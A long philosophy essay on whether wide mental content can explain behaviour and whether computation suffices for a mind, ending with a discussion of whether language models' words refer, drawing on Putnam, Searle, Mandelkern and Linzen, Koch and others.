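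Baker tries to show that a difference in wide content can also pass Fodor's test. In English, "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, but in another community it covers only jadeite. Two duplicates, one from each community, appear on matching quiz shows, and each looks at a piece of nephrite and says "The stone is jade". The English speaker is right and wins the prize, while her duplicate is wrong and loses. It is not a conceptual truth that someone who has a belief with certain truth conditions wins a prize, so Baker concludes that the difference in content passes.

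However, the English speaker would presumably have lost if she had given her answer on the other show, even though her belief would have been true. The prize seems to depend on how the judges use "jade", not on what she believes. Baker argues that any version of the swapping test strict enough to rule out wide beliefs would also rule out other relational properties, such as being a planet. A duplicate of the Earth drifting between the stars is not a planet, but it would follow the same orbit if put in the Earth's place. So Fodor has not shown that wide content is worse off than the relational properties he accepts, though the quiz show example does not establish that wide content explains anything.

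### The flask and the boiling water

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that a property can explain an effect without producing it. Suppose that a sealed glass flask cracks when the water in it boils. At the point where the crack begins, a particular molecule hits the glass hard enough to break a bond. The water's temperature doesn't break the bond, but it explains the crack because, at that temperature, some molecule was almost certain to hit the glass hard enough, even if that one had missed.

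Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature *programs for* the crack, meaning that it ensures, or makes it likely, that some property that produces the crack is present. They call an explanation of this kind a *program explanation*. They are comparing the temperature to a computer program, which ensures that a machine will do certain things, although the circuits physically carry them out.

The account treats Oscar's desire for water like the temperature and his brain state like the molecule. People can want water while in many different brain states, and the movements they need to make depend on where the tap is. If Oscar wants water and believes there is some in the tap, he is likely to be in some brain state that will get him to the tap. On Twin Earth, his counterpart's desire for XYZ makes the corresponding brain state likely. Both explanations can be correct even though the difference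 between water and XYZ does not affect how either man moves.

Program explanation gives an externalist a reason to reject the inference to step 4. Oscar would have moved in the same way with a different desire, but it doesn't follow that his actual desire is irrelevant.

An internalist can use the flask to make the opposite point. A flask of boiling alcohol might have cracked too, which suggests that the boiling explains the crack and the kind of liquid doesn't matter. Similarly, perhaps what the twins' desires have in common explains their movements. The externalist then needs a reason to prefer the wide explanation.

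Others object that program explanation counts too many things as explanatory. In the video game Pong, the ball's contact with the paddle on the screen ensures that the circuits will send the ball back, but it doesn't cause the bounce, since one patch of light doesn't push another. Jackson and Pettit can accept this, because they claim only that the contact explains the bounce. Someone who thinks beliefs cause behaviour will want an account of how they cause it, which program explanation doesn't give.

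### Whether wide beliefs are the right size

Yablo argues that wide beliefs can be causes because a cause should be *proportional* to its effect, meaning that it should include everything the effect required and no extra detail. Suppose a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson patch. It would still have pecked if the patch had been another shade of red, so the patch's redness is a better candidate for the cause than its being crimson.

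In Yablo's terms, x *screens off* y from an effect if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. He holds that a cause must screen off anything it is part of, and that none of its own parts may screen it off. He counts being red as "part" of being crimson because being crimson is a more specific way of being red.

This principle also helps explain how a pain, and not just the underlying brain state, can make someone wince. She would still have winced if the same pain had involved a slightly different brain state. But the principle seems to count against wide content. Oscar would still have reached for the tap if he had been in the same internal state without wanting water, so his internal state screens off his desire.

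Yablo replies that the principle only prevents a cause from being screened off by its own parts. He distinguishes *thick* intentional states from *thin* ones. A thick state includes enough internal detail to produce the behaviour even without the state's relations to the world. A thin state doesn't include any particular internal state of this kind, so it has no part that could screen it off. Wanting water seems fairly thin, since a chemist and a small child can both want water but think about it very differently.

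To rule out thin states as well, the internalist would need what Yablo calls *superproportionality*, the requirement that no other candidate of any kind screens off a cause. This requirement is too strong because, as an argument of Bertrand Russell's suggests, some later event between a cause and its effect would nearly always screen the cause off.

Yablo adds a rough calculation for *n* candidates that occur together, assuming that each is as likely as not to screen off any other. He puts the chance that they all rule one another out at:

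(1 − (1/4)^(n−1))^n

This is 56% for two candidates and 94% for four. The figure for two should be 50%, because the same two facts determine the outcome for both candidates, but the correction for four is tiny.

Yablo also describes cases in which a wide cause fits its effect better than an internal one. He gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. He could think this in countless ways, and what unites them seems to be that they are all beliefs about Paris, not anything internal. He also catches a ball because he sees it. Seeing the ball explains the catch better than even an accurate experience as of a ball in a certain place, because someone who sees the ball is also in a good position to track it as it moves.

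According to its abstract on PhilArchive, Anthony Newman's dissertation *Causal Efficacy and Externalist Mental Content* (2002) defends a stricter condition, on which a property does not help to produce an event if something has that property in virtue of another property that is already sufficient for the event. Oscar has his wide belief partly in virtue of his brain state, which, given his circumstances, seems sufficient for his movements, so on Newman's condition his belief would not be a cause of them. Yablo can answer that the brain state is sufficient only because it includes more than the effect needs. Which view is right depends on whether a cause is whatever produces the effect on a particular occasion or whatever the effect would reliably have depended on.

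### What triggers a movement and what built the mechanism

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske distinguishes *triggering causes* from *structuring causes*. When a room gets cold, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, which turns on the heating. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is the electrician's wiring, which explains why the bending strip turns on the heating and not the lights.

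On Dretske's account, content explains behaviour through structuring causes. Suppose a jay eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and gets sick. From then on, the sight of a butterfly that looks like a monarch puts the jay's brain into a state that causes it to stay away. This state came to have that effect because it indicated monarchs, so what it indicated helps to explain why the jay has this mechanism. If the jay later avoids a viceroy, a similar-looking butterfly, the viceroy triggers the movement, but monarchs are still part of the explanation of why the jay has the mechanism.

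Oscar's internal state likewise came to send him to the tap because it indicated water, and his counterpart's because it indicated XYZ. This difference in content does not have to make them move differently, just as two electricians working separately can install identical wiring.

Wim de Muijnck uses Dretske's distinction to defend the general view that relational properties can be causes. His *Causation by relational properties* (2002) argues that philosophers who reject this view confuse how events depend on one another with how objects interact.

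But a structuring cause explains why a mechanism exists, not what it is doing now. Once the jay has learned to stay away, its brain would work the same way whatever had happened in the past. Dretske says that changing such outside facts does not change a thing's causal powers. He can still say that the past explains why this state, rather than another, makes the jay stay away.

Swampman is a harder case for Dretske. He walks to Davidson's tap just as Davidson would, but no learning shaped his brain. If content explains behaviour only by having shaped a mechanism, it can't explain Swampman's walk, even though the walk looks as purposeful as Davidson's. Someone who thinks Swampman has no beliefs will accept this, but anyone else needs one of the other accounts.

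### What narrow descriptions do better

Even if wide content can explain some behaviour, psychologists might do better without it. Egan argues that classifying states more narrowly gives more general theories. If the inhabitants of a distant planet behaved as we do, a psychologist would want to explain what they had in common with us, whatever their history and surroundings, and wide classifications could hide those similarities.

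Egan adapts an example from Martin Davies. A component of one creature's visual system, the visex, calculates depth from the differences between two retinal images. A physically identical component of another creature's auditory system, the audex, helps process sounds. If someone swapped the two components, both creatures would carry on exactly as before. Egan concludes that the components are the same computational mechanism, and that even the rest of the body is just "environment" for it. Davies had used the example to argue for the opposite view.

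Egan seems right about how the component works, but narrow classifications are more general only in some respects. They group together duplicates in different surroundings, while wide classifications group together people who differ internally, such as everyone who believes she is in Paris. Which grouping is more useful depends on what we want to explain, and Egan herself says that generality is not the only aim of a theory.

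Gaukroger argues that wide content makes predictions worse. Suppose you are watching one of the twins but don't know which. If you know his internal state, you can predict that he will drink the watery liquid around him, and if you also know that he is on Earth, you can predict that it will be H2O. Learning that he grew up on Twin Earth doesn't improve the prediction. If you knew only his history and his thoughts about XYZ, you might wrongly predict that he would drink XYZ. Brian Loar similarly argues that you could read two duplicates' diaries and fully explain what the writers did without knowing which planet they lived on.

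This comparison favours narrow descriptions partly because Gaukroger assumes that we know the internal state. We rarely know other people's internal states in such detail, and we usually predict what they will do from reports such as "she wants water". Gaukroger could reply that only the narrow part of such a report helps, but as Egan notes, useful narrow contents have proved hard to specify, so wide reports may be the best we have.

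### A computer whose every step is local

In *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor gave up narrow content but still treated thinking as computation over representations with a certain structure (Brook and Stainton 1997, *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*). He argued that form and wide content normally go together, because cases like Twin Earth either do not occur or are accidents. So a local mechanism that responds only to form can reliably behave as we would expect from its wide contents.

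A greenhouse controller, which is a simple computer, shows how this could work. It measures how well the soil conducts electricity, stores the result as a number, and opens a water valve if the number is below 30. Wet soil conducts better than dry soil, so low numbers represent dry soil. An identical controller sits in a tank of brine, where low numbers represent weak brine and the valve lets in more salt. Given the same readings, the two controllers go through the same steps. What the numbers represent does not affect any step, but it helps answer some questions about the greenhouse controller.

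| Question | Answer | Does it need wide content? |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the valve open at noon? | The stored number was 25, and the program opens the valve below 30. | No |
| What would have happened if the number had been 40? | The valve would have stayed shut. | No |
| Why did water come out, and not brine? | The valve was connected to a water pipe. | No, only facts about the surroundings |
| Why does the program open the valve when the number is low? | The engineers wrote this rule because low numbers represented dry soil. | Yes, on Dretske's account |
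| Why do controllers with quite different circuits all water the plants in dry weather? | Each detects that the soil is dry. | Yes, on Yablo's account |
| Why did it water soil that was already wet? | A broken wire made it represent the soil as dry. | Yes, if the answer is to count this as an error |

Someone who prefers narrow explanations could try to replace the last three answers with facts about circuits, soil and engineers. This would work for any single opening of the valve. The error is harder to explain this way, because the broken wire produced the low number as lawfully as dry soil normally does. To say that the controller got something wrong, we need to say that the number was supposed to represent the soil.

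Whether the controller has content of its own or only the content its engineers gave it is a further question. But the example shows that a machine can work entirely by local steps even though some explanations of its behavior involve wide content. Carrie Figdor's *Semantic externalism and the mechanics of thought* (2009) argues for the stronger claim that wide content could itself be a cause in a computational mind. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, the usual argument against this depends on an assumption about neural structure that we have no good scientific reason to accept.

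The limiting argument does not depend on Figdor's stronger claim. If Jackson and Pettit, Yablo or Dretske are right about how Oscar's belief about water can explain why he goes to the tap, an internalist can't dismiss the belief's content just because Oscar's counterpart moves in the same way.

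## Whether computation could give a mind but not its particular beliefs

If beliefs have wide content, no internal computation is enough for a belief about water. Computation might still be enough for having a mind, if the surroundings determine only what that mind thinks about. Chalmers's thesis of computational sufficiency covers both having a mind and having particular mental properties, so the two claims need to be considered separately.

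### The mind claim and the belief claim

Let C range over computations that some physical system could implement, and let x range over the systems that the laws of nature permit. The *mind claim* is that some computation gives a mind to anything that implements it:

∃C ∀x (x implements C → x has a mind)

For a particular content p, the *belief claim* is:

∃C ∀x (x implements C → x believes that p)

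If Burge is right about the twins' beliefs, the limiting argument shows that the belief claim is false when p is that water is wet, because anyone who believes this could have had a counterpart on Twin Earth who ran the same computation but lacked the belief. The counterpart still has a mind, so she is not a counterexample to the mind claim.

Chalmers starts from the claim that implementing the right computation is enough for having a mind. He then suggests that every cognitive system implements some computation such that any other system implementing it would share "numerous specific mental properties" with the first. Twin Earth is compatible with this second claim too, since "numerous" does not mean "all".

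The two claims are harder to keep apart if a mind must have some content. A creature whose states were about nothing would have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and it is doubtful that this would be a mind in the sense that interests cognitive science. The mind claim would then require a *content claim*:

∃C ∀x (x implements C → for some p, x has an intentional state with content p)

The content claim requires every implementation to have some content, but that content can differ between implementations, just as raffle tickets have different numbers. Oscar and his counterpart each have some content, so Twin Earth doesn't refute the content claim. It doesn't support the claim either, and a defender of the mind claim has to explain why every implementation would have some content.

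### Leaving it to the surroundings

One explanation is that almost any surroundings provide something to think about. In *Duplicating Thoughts*, Ludwig (1996) imagines a chance physical duplicate of himself, a version of Swampman he calls Duped. A social externalist would probably say that Duped lacks some of Ludwig's thoughts if he is in another community, or in none, but that he has others. Someone who thinks content depends on a person's dispositions and *present* environment would presumably also say that Duped has some thoughts, whatever that environment is.

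This does not cover an implementation with no suitable environment, such as a computer in a sealed box that receives random inputs and happens to go through the right states. Davidson's later view is more demanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that thought is possible only for a creature that interacts with a second creature and an environment they share. No particular object has to be in that environment, but a solitary computer would not qualify. On such views, the most a computationalist can say is:

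∃C ∀x (x implements C and has suitable surroundings → x has a mind)

How large a concession this is depends on what counts as suitable. If a system needs only a camera and others to interact with, the claim that computation is enough for a mind requires only a small amendment. If the system needs a history of natural selection, as Millikan thinks, that claim fails along with the claim about beliefs.

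Ludwig argues that Twin Earth gives no support to this last view. To infer that a creature without the right surroundings has no thoughts because some thoughts depend on surroundings, we would have to assume that if some contents depend on surroundings, all do. He sees no reason to accept that assumption, and he tests it by supposing that he himself is Duped. He would then be wrong to think that he had a wife, colleagues and an invitation to write the paper, but he seems able to work out which thoughts he would still have.

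One might object that Ludwig is only projecting his own thoughts into Duped. Ludwig replies that he is imagining his thoughts staying just as he is aware of them while his past is different, and that if this were obviously incoherent, we would notice. That may be so, but Millikan doesn't claim that the incoherence is obvious. Ludwig concludes only that Duped *could* have thoughts, and that whether Duped *would* have them is an empirical question. If Ludwig is right, philosophy alone can't establish the mind claim, even for physical duplicates.

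### Contents that do not vary

If some contents were the same in every environment, a computationalist could explain them without appealing to the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers, in *Twenty-First Excursus*, calls an expression *Twin-Earthable* if someone could use it without deferring to others and have a twin whose corresponding word had a different extension. "Water" is Twin-Earthable. He thinks "zero", "two", "and", "cause" and "conscious" are not, at least in their core uses. Putnam's argument relies on samples with a hidden nature, so it does not extend to "zero", which has no samples.

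Burge's argument extends to "zero", since a speaker who defers to other people about the word's meaning could mean something else by it in another community. Chalmers's definition excludes deference for this reason. He denies that people use every word deferentially, and says that anyone who disagrees could compare twins whose communities are also twins.

So the belief claim may be true when p is, for example, that two is greater than zero. If it is, the content claim is true too, because all implementations of the relevant computation would share at least that belief.

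Duped's first-person thoughts are about Duped and not about Ludwig, so, as Ludwig points out, even an internalist must deny that duplicates share *all* their thoughts. If a computation guaranteed that whatever implemented it could think "I exist", it would guarantee each implementation a thought about itself. That would be enough for the content claim, but it would be enough for the belief claim only if we count all these thoughts as having the same content, as accounts that use centred worlds do.

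The argument from "zero" is incomplete, however, because Chalmers's twins share their conscious experiences as well as their functional organisation. The example therefore shows at most that the two together fix the content. To show that organisation is enough, Chalmers also needs his argument that organisation fixes experience. Millikan would also deny that Swampman's word "zero" means anything. In reply to a related objection, Chalmers says that causal theories of reference are most plausible for names and natural kind terms, and look hopeless for a word like "and". This seems right about theories that require contact with the thing referred to, but Millikan's theory appeals to a word's function, which even "and" could have.

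Justin Fisher argues that no mental property is determined solely by what is inside the head. He describes a species whose brains work properly only because pulses of cosmic rays hit them every hundredth of a second, and another whose brains work properly only without the pulses. Members of the two species could have physically identical brains for a moment, even though one was driving down a road and the other was playing the saxophone. Chalmers accepts the example but answers that the two brains have different functional organisations, because one is about to receive a pulse and so they are disposed to change in different ways.

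This protects the mind claim, since the two do not implement the same computation. But it also makes the limiting argument's first premise, that internal duplicates always implement the same computations, not quite true. To fix the premise, we have to count people as duplicates only if they share these short-term dispositions as well as their present physical state. Oscar and his counterpart share both, so the argument still applies to them.

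### The Middle Way

Many philosophers who accept the mind claim but not every belief claim hold that beliefs have narrow content as well as their ordinary wide content. Newman (2002) calls this view the Middle Way in *Causal efficacy and externalist mental content*. It suits a computationalist, because if computation fixes narrow content, every implementation has some content wherever it is.

Newman rejects the Middle Way and argues that Fodor's influential case for it is incoherent. Since he also denies that wide content can cause behaviour, he has to explain what is wrong with the arguments of Putnam, Burge and Kripke. He answers that these philosophers ignore propositions that are true or false only relative to a person, place or time. If the twins believe a proposition of this kind, they could believe the same thing even though H2O makes it true for one and XYZ makes it true for the other.

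On Newman's view, Twin Earth refutes neither the mind claim nor the belief claim. Either claim could still be false, because content could depend entirely on what is inside someone without depending on computation. John Searle holds a view like this.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it. Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a book of rules in English. The rules tell him which shapes to hand out when he receives certain others. The people outside call the batches a "script", a "story" and "questions", and call what he hands back "answers", but he doesn't know this. With good enough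 rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, though he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that the symbols have "only a syntax but no semantics", and that no program is enough for understanding, because he could follow any program in the same way without understanding the symbols.

Searle in the room is a counterexample to the belief claim, because he gives the right answer about the hamburger without believing anything about a hamburger. But he implements the program and has a mind, so his case alone doesn't refute the mind claim. To reject that claim, he must also argue that the program adds nothing to the understanding he already has, so a machine with only the program would understand nothing.

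The usual reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him. John McCarthy, in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), compares the man to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr Jekyll. Everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the process might, if it meets certain other conditions for understanding. Chalmers can give this reply because he already accepts that one physical system can have two minds. The reply shows that Searle's own ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the process understands it, but it gives no reason to think that the process understands anything.

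### The robot reply

The program seems to lack any connection to hamburgers, so an externalist will naturally suggest adding one. If the computer were inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs that let it see, walk, hammer nails and eat, its symbols would have causes and effects in the world, as ours do.

One of Searle's two objections to the robot reply is that anyone who makes it already concedes that thinking isn't just manipulating symbols, because the reply adds causal relations to the outside world. He is right, and an externalist should agree. The reply supports only the amended claim that computation is enough for a mind in suitable surroundings.

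He also argues that the connections add no understanding. He imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and some of the symbols he hands out move the legs. He doesn't know this, and he still understands only his rules. He concludes that the robot has no intentional states and is "simply moving about as a result of its electrical wiring and its program".

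This is least convincing against an externalist. Externalists hold that content depends partly on facts a thinker may be unable to discover. In 1750, for example, Oscar did not know which compound his word "water" referred to. If a theory like Dretske's is correct, the content of the robot's states depends on how they came to respond to hamburgers, not on whether the person shuffling its symbols knows about the camera. But Oscar understood his word in some way, while Searle does not understand his symbols at all. Someone who finds this difference important will look inside the thinker for what is missing. Searle thinks it lies in the brain's biological causal powers, which other materials might or might not share.

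### Content from experience

Another candidate is conscious experience. Horgan and Tienson (2002) define *phenomenal duplicates* as creatures whose experiences are exactly alike throughout their existence, and argue that such creatures share a pervasive kind of content. Suppose you seem to see a picture hanging crooked. Your phenomenal duplicate might be a brain in a vat with no picture in front of it, but its experience would still be accurate only if a picture were hanging crooked there. So the experience itself seems to determine how things must be for it to be accurate.

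They extend this to thought. "Visiting relatives can be boring" can be about relatives who visit or about going to see them, and the two readings feel different to hear, though the sounds are the same. They call content fixed by experience in this way *phenomenal intentionality*. Since they also hold that experience depends only on what is inside the head, they conclude that theories which trace all content to causes, learning or evolution are fundamentally mistaken. On their view, surroundings still determine what a thought refers to. A deluded duplicate of an ordinary person, with no contact with cats, would have thoughts that purport to be about a certain kind of furry animal but refer to no actual kind.

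Many defenders of phenomenal intentionality go further. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel lists as one of their central theses that phenomenal intentionality is the source of all intentionality. The most common argument is that whatever tracks rabbits also tracks undetached rabbit parts, so tracking can't explain why we think of rabbits rather than of their parts. Only experience, they say, can make a thought determinate. Kriegel distinguishes four versions of the thesis, which differ mainly over unconscious states, such as the belief you had before reading this sentence that 13.46 is greater than 8.27. On all four, a system that could never have experiences would have no content of its own, though people could give its states a meaning, as they do with words on a page.

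This makes both claims depend on whether computation is enough for experience. If it is, every implementation of the right computation has the same experiences and therefore some of the same contents, even in a sealed box. If it isn't, a computer could run the automaton for Oscar's brain and have no beliefs at all, rather than beliefs about something else. Horgan and Tienson say that experience presumably depends, by natural law, on what happens in the brain, which leaves open whether the brain's organisation or its material matters. They add that nobody can explain why a physical or functional state should come with a particular experience, and that the mystery now includes why the experience should be about anything.

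The argument that experience determines content is stronger for perception than for belief. A thought about visiting relatives may feel different because its content is different, in which case the feeling doesn't explain the content. Bailey and Richards (2013) argue that experience could determine content only if the two varied together in a certain way, and that Horgan, Tienson and George Graham have not shown that they do. Bailey and Richards see too little reason to think that experience determines the content of even perceptual beliefs.

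The table sets out what each position implies for the two claims.

| Position | Is some computation enough for a mind? | Is some computation enough for a particular belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Yes | Yes, unless its content depends on surroundings |
| Twin Earth, taken alone | Left open | Not for beliefs about water |
| The Middle Way | Yes, if computation fixes narrow content | Not for ordinary beliefs about water |
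| Newman | Left open | Left open, but surroundings are no obstacle |
| Ludwig | An open empirical question, even for physical duplicates | Not for beliefs about a particular person expressed with "I"; otherwise open |
| Davidson and Millikan | No, a suitable history is also necessary | No |
| Searle | No | No |
| Kriegel's thesis that all content comes from experience | Only if it is enough for experience | Only if it is enough for experience, and not for beliefs with wide content |

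## Whether a language model's words refer

Searle's room takes in and gives out only symbols, and so does a text-only language model. A *language model* is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict how a text will continue. Suppose someone asks a model who proved that arithmetic is incomplete, and it answers "Peano". Kurt Gödel proved this, so the answer looks like a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It is a claim about Peano only if the word in the answer *refers* to him, meaning that it stands for that particular man.

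Words can refer even if whatever produced them has no beliefs. When a photocopier copies a page about Peano, the name on the copy refers to him. So if a model's words refer, it doesn't follow that the model has a mind, or that it refers to anything in the way a speaker does.

### Putnam's ant and his typing machine

In *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam describes an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and isn't trying to draw him, so Putnam says the trail does not depict him. He then describes a machine that converses in English so well that people can't tell it from a person, but it has no senses and can only exchange typed text. People connect the word "apple" to the world by seeing apples, and by buying some after saying they will. The machine has no such connections, and two of these machines connected to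 each other would go on chatting even if the rest of the world disappeared. Putnam therefore thinks the machine's talk of apples is no more about apples than the ant's trail is about Churchill.

The machine is connected to apples through its programmers, who have seen some, but Putnam thinks this connection is too weak for its words to refer to them. The same machine could in principle have existed even if apples had not, and its output would stay the same if all apples vanished. Neither point seems decisive for an externalist. Oscar also has a counterpart who has never come across water, but Oscar's own word still refers to water. And if all the world's elms died overnight, people who hadn't heard the news would go on talking about elms as before.

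Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar case against language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well. But when a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks.

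Bender and Koller's prediction about performance is out of date, since language models now give sensible answers to much harder practical questions. Many models also accept images, so the argument applies directly only to those that learned from text alone. But good answers would not have persuaded Putnam that a model's words refer, because the machine he imagined also gave good answers. Bender and Koller were also mainly asking whether a system could *learn* meanings from text, which leaves open whether its words have meanings even if it hasn't learned them.

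Externalism also supplies the main argument that a language model's words do refer. Putnam could not tell elms from beeches, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because other people could tell them apart. Perhaps a machine's words can also be connected to the world through the people whose writing it learned from. Both sides agree that words need some connection to the world. They disagree about whether a speaker can borrow all her connections from other people or must have some of her own, and about what she has to do to borrow one.

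### Borrowing a name

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) imagine ants at a picnic forming a pattern that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, who is taking a logic class, then sends the same sentence in a text message. He knows of Peano only from an article that consisted of that one false sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano.

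Luke's beliefs can't explain how he refers to Peano. The only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel, and he has no way to tell the two men apart. His word is connected to Peano through its history, because he got the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. A model could learn the name from the same article. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that a model's words can't refer because it has access only to their form. The words it learned from already had a history of referring to things, and that history can determine what a word refers to even if the speaker knows nothing about that history.

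They don't claim that this settles the matter, because a model must also belong to a community of speakers in whatever way borrowing requires. They say only that models seem to belong, since models converse in fairly ordinary ways. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to exchange messages on it. If Izzy writes that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, most people would presumably say he is referring to Peano.

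Izzy is a good counterexample to the view that reference requires seeing or touching things. His case gives less support to the claim that a model's words refer, because he is human. When he writes "Get me out of here!", we assume that he wants to get out, and that assumption may be why we take his other messages seriously.

On Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have such an intention in the undemanding sense in which a small child has one. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model doesn't need one. He assumes that models have no mental states, and he separates learning a name from using it later. People usually use names automatically, so later uses require only that the speaker not intend to depart from the usual reference, and a model without intentions meets this condition.

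Learning a name requires more, because something has to make the learner's future uses continue those of earlier speakers. In people, this is the intention to use the name as others do, and Koch thinks training plays the same role in a model. During the main stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text and is adjusted to reduce its errors, so it comes to use words as the writers did. Koch adds that training also rules out cases like Kripke's, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark.

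He similarly adapts Evans's theory that a name refers to the main source of speakers' information. In a model, the corresponding information could be data about which words often occur around the name. That data comes from people's writing, and so ultimately from whatever they were writing about.

The weak point is that training makes a model use a name in the same pattern as people do, which is not the same as making it refer to the same thing. Two communities can use a word in the same pattern for different things, as Earth and Twin Earth did in 1750. Koch can answer that the model learned from only one of them. But then the word's history determines what it refers to, and training only keeps the model's use in the usual pattern.

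### Why "water" does not refer to oxygen

Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, denies that a word's history is generally enough to explain its reference. He relies on the theory that "Why P?" is always short for "Why P rather than Q?". To answer, we have to cite a *difference-maker*, a cause of P that has no counterpart in the other case. For example, the disease paresis develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and in only about one in ten of them. If John had untreated syphilis and José and Maryan didn't, that still explains why he got paresis and they didn't.

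Now compare two questions about reference:

1. Why does "water" refer to H2O rather than XYZ?
2. Why does "water" refer to H2O rather than oxygen?

The history of the word "water" settles whether it refers to H2O or XYZ, because only H2O is part of that history. But it can't settle whether the word refers to water or oxygen. People encountered oxygen wherever they encountered water, so any causal chain that leads back to one also leads back to the other.

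Chemists do not use "water" only in the presence of pure H2O, which makes it hard to explain what the word refers to by adding that ordinary speakers defer to them. For example, chemists ask for glasses of drinking water, which is not pure. If we count only their scientific communications, we have to explain how ordinary speakers defer to just those uses, which is hard to do without mentioning beliefs or intentions. Usage also varies within the laboratory. A chemist who needs a warm water bath will accept water with the normal mixture of isotopes, but one running an isotope-sensitive experiment may not.

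This is a good objection to the idea that causal history alone originally gives a word its reference, but it applies to people as much as to models. Our word "water" refers to water and not to oxygen, so something fixed its reference, perhaps the intentions of the people who introduced the word. A model would not have to fix the reference again. If the people who wrote its training text were referring to water, and the model's words inherit their reference, then the model's words refer to water too.

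The dispute is about what inheriting a reference requires. Ostertag points out that Kripke made the speaker's intention part of every link in the chain. He accepts that a model's words could refer if the model had suitable intentions, or if reference did not depend on deferring to other people's usage, but he doubts that either is true.

### Ambiguity and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that every meaningful use of a word requires intentions. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking of the flying mammal, when everyone else can see a piece of sports equipment there. The others take her to mean the equipment. Yet what she said seems false, so her intention matters even when it conflicts with the obvious interpretation.

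They think this holds for all words, because any string of sounds could belong to countless possible languages. "Boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean the luggage space of a car in Britain, and something about the speaker must determine which variety of English she is using. The intention need not be explicit. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and what she means depends on which concept led her to speak.

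According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, models lack even implicit intentions of this kind, for three reasons. A model breaks text into *tokens*, short strings of characters that often do not match words or other units of meaning. It then works with vectors, lists of numbers that could just as well stand for proteins or brain scans. And since training rewards it only for predicting tokens, any beliefs it had would be about tokens. They conclude that its output means nothing, and that readers give it an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Readers can still learn from the output, for instance that bats are mammals that can fly.

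The argument from training doesn't establish its conclusion. Natural selection favoured brains that helped people survive and reproduce, but most human beliefs are about other things.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model uses the same vector for "bat" whichever meaning is relevant. They object to theories like Evans's on similar grounds, since millions of people are called Muhammad but the name has only one vector. If that vector's main source were the famous boxer, a model that told some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. But a word has the same vector in every context only when it enters the model. Later vectors also reflect the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research which found that in BERT, an early language model, the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. So a model may well have something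 that plays the role of Sita's two concepts.

A cluster isn't about animals just because it is separate from the others, but an externalist expects history to make it about animals. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's definition of an implicit intention is also undemanding, requiring only a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. By that definition, whether models have such intentions depends largely on whether their internal states represent anything.

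### What the designers intended

If words need intentions behind them to refer, the intentions of the people who built the model may be enough. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends this view by comparing models with simpler automatic systems. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends it an automatic message for "SAMUEL". Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but the name refers to one of them because of what he wrote on a form and what the bank's system is for. Similarly, the temperature shown on a thermostat can be true. On this view, ChatGPT's names refer too, because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers.

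The essay rejects Koch's account because a model uses its training text only as data about sequences of words. It compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where what the books say doesn't matter. The comparison is not quite fair, because the count produces a number, while a model uses a name in sentences because people used the name in similar sentences. The essay also relies on ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which is not strong evidence.

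Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a different problem for such views. Suppose one team builds a model as a chatbot, and another builds the same model just to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if only the first team's model produced meaningful text.

### Words other than names and kind terms

The arguments so far have concerned words like "Peano" and "water", but much of any text consists of other kinds of words. Søgaard (2025) writes in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that Giosuè Baggio and Elliot Murphy seem to accept the historical account for certain parts of speech but not as a general explanation of reference. Koch defends his conclusion only for names and *paradigm terms*, which apply to anything of the same type as certain samples. Paradigm terms may include "money" and "woman" as well as "gold" and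 "tiger", but presumably not "and".

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill have suggested that a model's words can get meaning from their relations to one another, which is a version of the conceptual role theory. If a model draws the same inferences with "and" as we do, perhaps its "and" means what ours does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND gate fits the same pattern, though its inputs may be only voltages. The pattern amounts to "and" only if what it joins already has meaning. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the model's "and" means what ours does, because if the model's names and kind terms refer, the sentences it joins with "and" may well have meaning.

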